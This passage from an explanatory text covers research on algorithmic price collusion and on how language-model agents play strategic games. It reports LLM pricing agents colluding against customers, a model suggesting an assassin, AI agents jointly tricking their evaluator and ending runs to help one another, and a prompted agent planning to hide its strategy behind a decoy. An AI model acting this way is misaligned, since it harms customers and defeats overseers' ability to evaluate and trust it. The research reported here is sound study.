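Q-learning may be too slow for most real markets. With moderate settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or roughly eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Firms could train programs in a simulation first, but much of what they learn applies only to one opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its former level. Critics including den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel have also pointed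 to practical barriers such as long, costly training and the risk that competitors exploit the algorithm.

### Gas stations in Germany

Pricing software for gas stations became widely available in Germany in 2017, and a national database already recorded every station's prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study what happened when stations adopted the software.

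The researchers could not directly observe which stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so they looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather (summarized in Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

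Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore based their estimates on adoption across each station's brand, since a brand's headquarters may encourage or subsidize new technology. They estimated that adoption raised *margins*, the difference between price and cost, by about 15 percent. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted, and did not rise otherwise. In an earlier working paper, Assad had estimated an average increase of 9 percent, and an increase of 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

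Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern resembles punishment and fits less well with Brown and MacKay's model, in which prices can rise for everyone when only one firm has faster software. However, nobody outside the companies knows what the software does or whether competing stations bought it from the same supplier. A shared supplier could use data from all its customers to coordinate prices, even if no program had learned to collude.

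### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models avoid the main practical objection to Q-learning because they need no market-specific training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each firm's agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 previous periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told it to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

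The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits were close to a monopolist's, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. With the second, each firm averaged 28.6 in profit, a profit gain of about 55 percent. When agents with different prompts competed, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

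Failure to learn is a less likely explanation here, because when GPT-4 controlled the only firm in a market, it came close to the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three runs.

There is some evidence that the agents set prices to avoid price wars. The researchers returned to early points in the sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04, or 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. These experiments show that the notes influence prices, but the effect is small, and erasing the original notes may account for part of it.

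The evidence that the agents punished one another is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first prompt, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by only about 1 cent in the next period. With the second prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In the theory of repeated games, less patient players find it harder to sustain cooperation, but the average price barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Their behavior therefore looks more like caution picked up in training than a calculated equilibrium, although nobody has traced its source.

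Fish and colleagues ran the 42 main sessions with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, and the tests with replaced notes and with less patient agents from September 2024 to April 2025. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Over 21 sessions, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a profit gain of about 43 percent. GPT-5.2 colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but still charged well above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

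Collusion can take other forms too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market among themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used messages to collude. Researchers are now looking for ways to prevent collusion, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

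### Efficient for whom?

In the pricing game, mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient for the two firms and maximizes their welfare. The calculation changes once it includes customers, who gain whenever they pay less than a product is worth to them. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the standard formula puts their total gain at

25 × ln[exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

per 100 potential customers. The table compares three prices, assuming that both firms charge the same.

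| Price | Firms' combined profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| 1.47 (competition) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.92, the firms gain 22.9 and the customers lose 38.8. The best outcome for the firms is therefore the worst of the three for firms and customers combined, so which outcome is socially efficient depends on whether customers are counted.

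The monopoly price is Pareto efficient, even when customers are counted, if they cannot pay the firms to lower it, because any lower price leaves at least one firm worse off. Pareto efficiency alone is therefore not enough to identify the problem. If customers could pay the firms to charge 1.47, everyone could gain. Prices above the monopoly level, which GPT-4 sometimes chose, are inefficient even without such payments, because both firms and their customers would be better off if the prices fell to the monopoly level.

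Collusion does not always reduce total welfare. Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same amount to both, with the winner paying its own bid. When they stressed in the prompt that lower bids bring higher profits, each agent's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent when they stressed that higher bids win more often. The extra profit came entirely from the seller, and total welfare did not change because the item was worth the same to either bidder.

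The same conflict arises with the readable programs of earlier sections. In a 2015 paper cited by Calvano and colleagues, Salcedo argues that pricing algorithms will inevitably collude if each firm can periodically decode its rival's algorithm while that algorithm stays fixed. Being able to read each other's code helps sellers cooperate, but it may leave their customers worse off.

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, so Clark and Ershov think a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no law in most countries. They suggest that regulators test algorithms in simulated markets, for instance to see whether they punish price cuts. If the algorithm is a language model, the regulator would also have to test the firm's prompt, because a few ordinary words in it can change the price.

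## Language-model agents in games

Like the pricing agents built on GPT-4, many agents that now shop, negotiate and write software for people run on large language models and follow no plan written by their designers. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had in mind programs whose rules someone had set in advance. Language models differ from these programs in their strategies, goals and ability to make commitments, although they can also write such programs.

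### A strategy that nobody wrote

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the network computes a score for every possible next token, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model must answer "cooperate" or "defect," and "cooperate" scores higher by 2. The model answers "cooperate" 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 0.5. Holt's model of noisy choice in the Traveler's Dilemma has the same form, with μ in place of *T*.

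A language model is, in a strict sense, a strategy, because it has a definite probability of cooperating after every history of play as long as its parameters, prompt and temperature stay the same. But its designer cannot read these probabilities off the parameters, and would have to estimate them by sampling the model many times after each history. A ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma has 349,525 possible histories, counting the empty one before the first round.

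The model's goals are also hard to identify. Hadfield and Koh describe how they are shaped in several stages. The developer first trains a network to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjusts it to give answers that people rate highly or that fit a list of principles. When someone uses the model, the developer usually adds hidden instructions to the user's own. Hadfield and Koh compare this process to an incomplete contract, because a developer cannot specify in advance everything the model should do. In one case they cite, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it then also suggested that a user unhappy with their spouse hire an assassin.

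Designers only partly choose the goals of language-model agents. A designer can tell a model to maximize profit, for example, but cannot be sure that it will try to.

### Do their choices fit a utility function?

Economists try to infer an agent's goals from its choices when they can't observe the goals directly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Two axioms require that the agent can compare any two options and that, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The other two concern gambles, and under one of them an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

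Hadfield and Koh list several studies in which language models behaved consistently with expected-utility theory, possibly because their training data included economics textbooks. But they caution against concluding that existing economic models will fit AI agents. They argue that evidence about how these agents behave is still too limited, that the technology is changing fast, and that small differences from human behavior can grow when many agents interact. They cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that questions whether language models have stable preferences. On tests of economic reasoning in strategic settings, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 percent better than guessing. In another study, almost all the models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximizing profit.

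Newer models are more consistent, at least when they can reason before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned first. Models that did not reason first were so inconsistent that Tak and colleagues consider their use in economic or game-theoretic settings unfounded.

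A closer study of one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, found that when it had to choose between a certain payment and a gamble, it almost always took the option with the higher expected value. For example, a 10 percent chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so by this rule it beats a certain $5. The model also showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. However, it strongly preferred gambles with known odds to those with unknown odds.

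The model's preferences changed when the prompt described an emotion. When prompted to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, and when prompted to feel angry, it gambled even when the certain payment was worth more. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so its choices under any one prompt were still fairly consistent. These shifts in preference are a problem for game theory, which takes the players' payoffs as fixed. In a negotiation, the other side's messages become part of the model's input, so an opponent might be able to change the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs.

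Two other papers also treat stable preferences as an open question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers utilities from the probabilities a model gives to each token. A model's architecture doesn't guarantee that these utilities will be consistent, so the paper proposes tests, such as whether two labels for the same option receive the same probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard way of training models on human ratings assumes that the ratings reflect one consistent score. Newer methods relax this assumption, and according to the survey nobody has yet applied economists' standard consistency tests to the resulting models.

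### Defection in games played once

Varian expected more computing power to bring software closer to perfect rationality. In small games played once, recent language models play much as game theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor and gives each of the three players 0.5.

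| Game | Each player's payoff if all defect | Each player's payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma with claims from $2 to $5 | 2 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 |
| Public goods game with three players | 1 | 1.5 |

*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without its reasoning mode. All the recent models defected in nearly every case. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20 percent of the time. It sometimes recognized that an action was dominant and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable." *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which shares some authors with *CoopEval*, reports a similar result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-4o was the only one of nine models that cooperated.

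Language-model agents follow the predictions of game theory more closely than people do, and they earn less as a result. When two recent models play this Traveler's Dilemma, they typically earn $2 each instead of $5. People might also make low claims in this version, because the reward for undercutting is large compared with the range of claims, and Holt's students moved toward the equilibrium under similar conditions.

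Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less than other models. In their own experiments, the recent models defected whether or not they reasoned first. The team speculates that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. If so, switching off a model's reasoning mode does not show how it would behave without that training.

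Small changes in wording that leave the payoffs unchanged can reverse the models' decision to defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating as the prompt gave a higher score for the two players' similarity. Three of them sometimes cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities.

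Agents outside such experiments may not act purely in their own interest. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that in July 2026 many OpenAI agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and that some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Self-interest does not readily explain this, but agents that cared more about a shared goal than about their own runs would have had a reason to do it.

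### Commitments that come from outside

A language model cannot bind itself by saying that it will cooperate. It may choose differently when the time comes, and its owner can change the prompt or replace the model. Commitment therefore has to come from the surrounding system. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to provide it or to make defection costly:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
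- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and can see how each partner has behaved. In a fuller version, they can also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can delegate their moves to a mediator.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if the probability of another round is at least one half, and here it is 0.8. A contract could make cooperation dominant by requiring a lone defector to transfer 2 to the other player. Each player would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player did.

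Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can produce, in equilibrium, the payoffs of any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the base game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. But the theorem does not rule out equilibria in which everyone defects. Any difference in how well these arrangements worked therefore depends on how the models played.

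The table shows results averaged over all four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). In the first column of results, every model has an equal share of the population. For the second, the researchers used replicator dynamics to calculate what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earned more. They could not do this for reputation, where partners keep changing.

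| Arrangement | Equal shares | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, competition between models drives out the few that cooperate. Under any of these arrangements, it instead drives out the models that play badly, and nearly all end up cooperating. However, no model changed its behavior in this calculation. The researchers also ran each combination of models, game and arrangement only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any particular pair.

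Each model also had to propose a mediator or contract, and the players then voted on the proposals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. The models did worse on contracts for the trust game, where Claude succeeded 83 percent of the time and the others between 50 and 67 percent.

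One good proposal was often enough, because in most settings at least one usually won every player's approval. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even after a good mediator had won the vote, which helps explain why contracts worked better at first. Contracts also helped some models more than others. Claude scored 56 on the same scale, while Gemini without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

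Reputation worked poorly because many models began by defecting. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except Gemini defected at least half the time. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The fuller version of reputation did slightly worse than the simpler one, but the difference was within the margin of error. Showing fewer past rounds tended to increase cooperation, although theory gives no obvious reason to expect this.

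Language-model agents can benefit from commitment and can design the terms themselves, but in the experiments the experimenters' software enforced those terms. Outside the laboratory, a mediator or contract would need someone to run it and, in many cases, a way to move money between the players.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Models cooperate far more in some repeated games, even when they know which round is last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded almost 827,000 decisions. The games included a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, for which backward induction predicts defection in every round.

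The models behaved similarly in competitive games, for example by bidding truthfully in Vickrey auctions. But their overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites an analysis in which people cooperated about 37 percent of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

These overall rates are not strictly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat, and only once in each combination. The cheaper models also played against each other, so they may have met less cooperative opponents. But the difference remains in rounds after the opponent had cooperated.

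| Model | Cooperates after opponent cooperates | Cooperates after opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models behaved roughly like Tit for Tat or grim trigger. Llama cooperated more with opponents that had just defected, so an opponent could exploit it by defecting.

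The cooperative models also differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and never in round ten. This fits a well-known account of reputation in game theory, in which a player cooperates to earn trust and stops cooperating at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Affonso suggests that this model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may not apply backward induction to such decisions.

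*CoopEval* gives a reason to doubt the first explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the cooperative models in Affonso's study, but it defected when Tewolde and colleagues had it play dilemmas only once. A model that valued cooperation for its own sake might be expected to cooperate in both settings. Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximize its own points, while Affonso's prompts gave the rules, the history and a request for a choice. That instruction, or the earlier rounds of cooperation in Affonso's study, may explain the difference.

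Cooperation rates also change between versions of a model. Among Google's cheaper models, the rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so OpenAI's decline may be confined to its small models. A designer who upgrades to a newer model may therefore unintentionally submit a very different strategy.

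The same model can behave differently from one experiment to the next. Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, but it cooperated in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how the length of a model's memory affects cooperation. In another of that study's games, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100 percent of the time with no memory of earlier rounds, 0.2 percent with memory of one round, 99.3 percent with three and never with five. These models answered without reasoning first, and *The Memory Curse* attributes such swings to instability rather than deliberate retaliation.

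Reasoning appears to make models respond more systematically to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cooperated about 91 percent of the time with a generous partner and 18 percent with an extortionate one. They gave more weight to the partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. Better reasoning therefore seems to favor defection in games where defection is the dominant strategy, and conditional cooperation in games where a partner can reward it.

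### Programs that language models write

A language model can write a short program that others can read, whereas nobody can read a plan from its parameters. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington studied such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines. The model must predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

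A model might recognize a famous strategy by its name, so the researchers prepared two harder versions. In the masked version, they removed comments and replaced the names of strategies. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless strings. The table shows the share of correct answers. The first two models reasoned before answering by default, and the researchers told the others to do so.

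| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Weaker models did much worse without reasoning. Mistral Small was only 40.2 percent accurate on the original code when it had to answer immediately. Models also made more mistakes about programs that used random numbers.

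These scores show that models can follow the logic of a strategy without relying on names. But random guessing would be right half the time, and the best model was still wrong about one program in eight. The test also uses the simplest possible opponent. It is much harder to predict what a program does against an opponent that reads its code, as FairBot does.

The researchers then had agents play program games. All the agents used the language model Kimi K2, and each pair played ten matches. Before each match, each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each received the other's code as text. An agent could see its opponent's program from the previous match but couldn't see the new one until it had written its own.

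The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's color, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone.

Each agent received one of three instructions. GPT-4o then classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one.

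| Instruction | Typical programs |
|---|---|
| Maximize your score | Mixed attempts to exploit the opponent with defenses against exploitation |
| Maximize your score cooperatively, without deception | Mostly defended themselves, sometimes copied the opponent's logic and rarely tried to exploit it |
| Maximize your score, using deception where it helps | Tried to exploit the opponent most often, and were the only ones to use feints regularly |

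Agents instructed to be deceptive did not score much higher than their opponents, and all three types generally did best against cooperative agents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the others. In this setting, the designers' choice of goal clearly affected the agents' strategies, even though the goal was only a few sentences in a prompt.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing which coin to pursue. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and pick the best reply. To hide this, it planned to include a harmless-looking decoy function and avoid mentioning simulation. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but lacked the decoy. A model's stated plan can thus differ from the program it writes, even when the plan is for its own use.

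The programs analyzed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of Tit for Tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and do not need to read its code. Their cooperation is therefore better evidence that language models can use reciprocity than that they can reach the program equilibria described by Tennenholtz. A one-round Prisoner's Dilemma would be a clearer test of program equilibrium, because reading the code would be the only way to make cooperation conditional.

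Unlike language models, such programs are fixed strategies that the other side can read. In the experiment, the researchers' computer ran exactly the code each agent submitted. This committed each agent to its program for only one match, because the agents could rewrite their programs before the next. Even within a match, the commitment depended on the researchers to run the submitted code, just as Tennenholtz's programs depend on a trusted computer.

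Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to see which instruction would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over from every starting mix. The researchers suggest that Tit for Tat helped cooperative agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is easy to program, while a good strategy for the Coin Game has to track positions on the grid. Kimi K2's training data also probably included a great deal about Tit for Tat. Cooperation may therefore be harder for these agents to sustain in games without well-known solutions.
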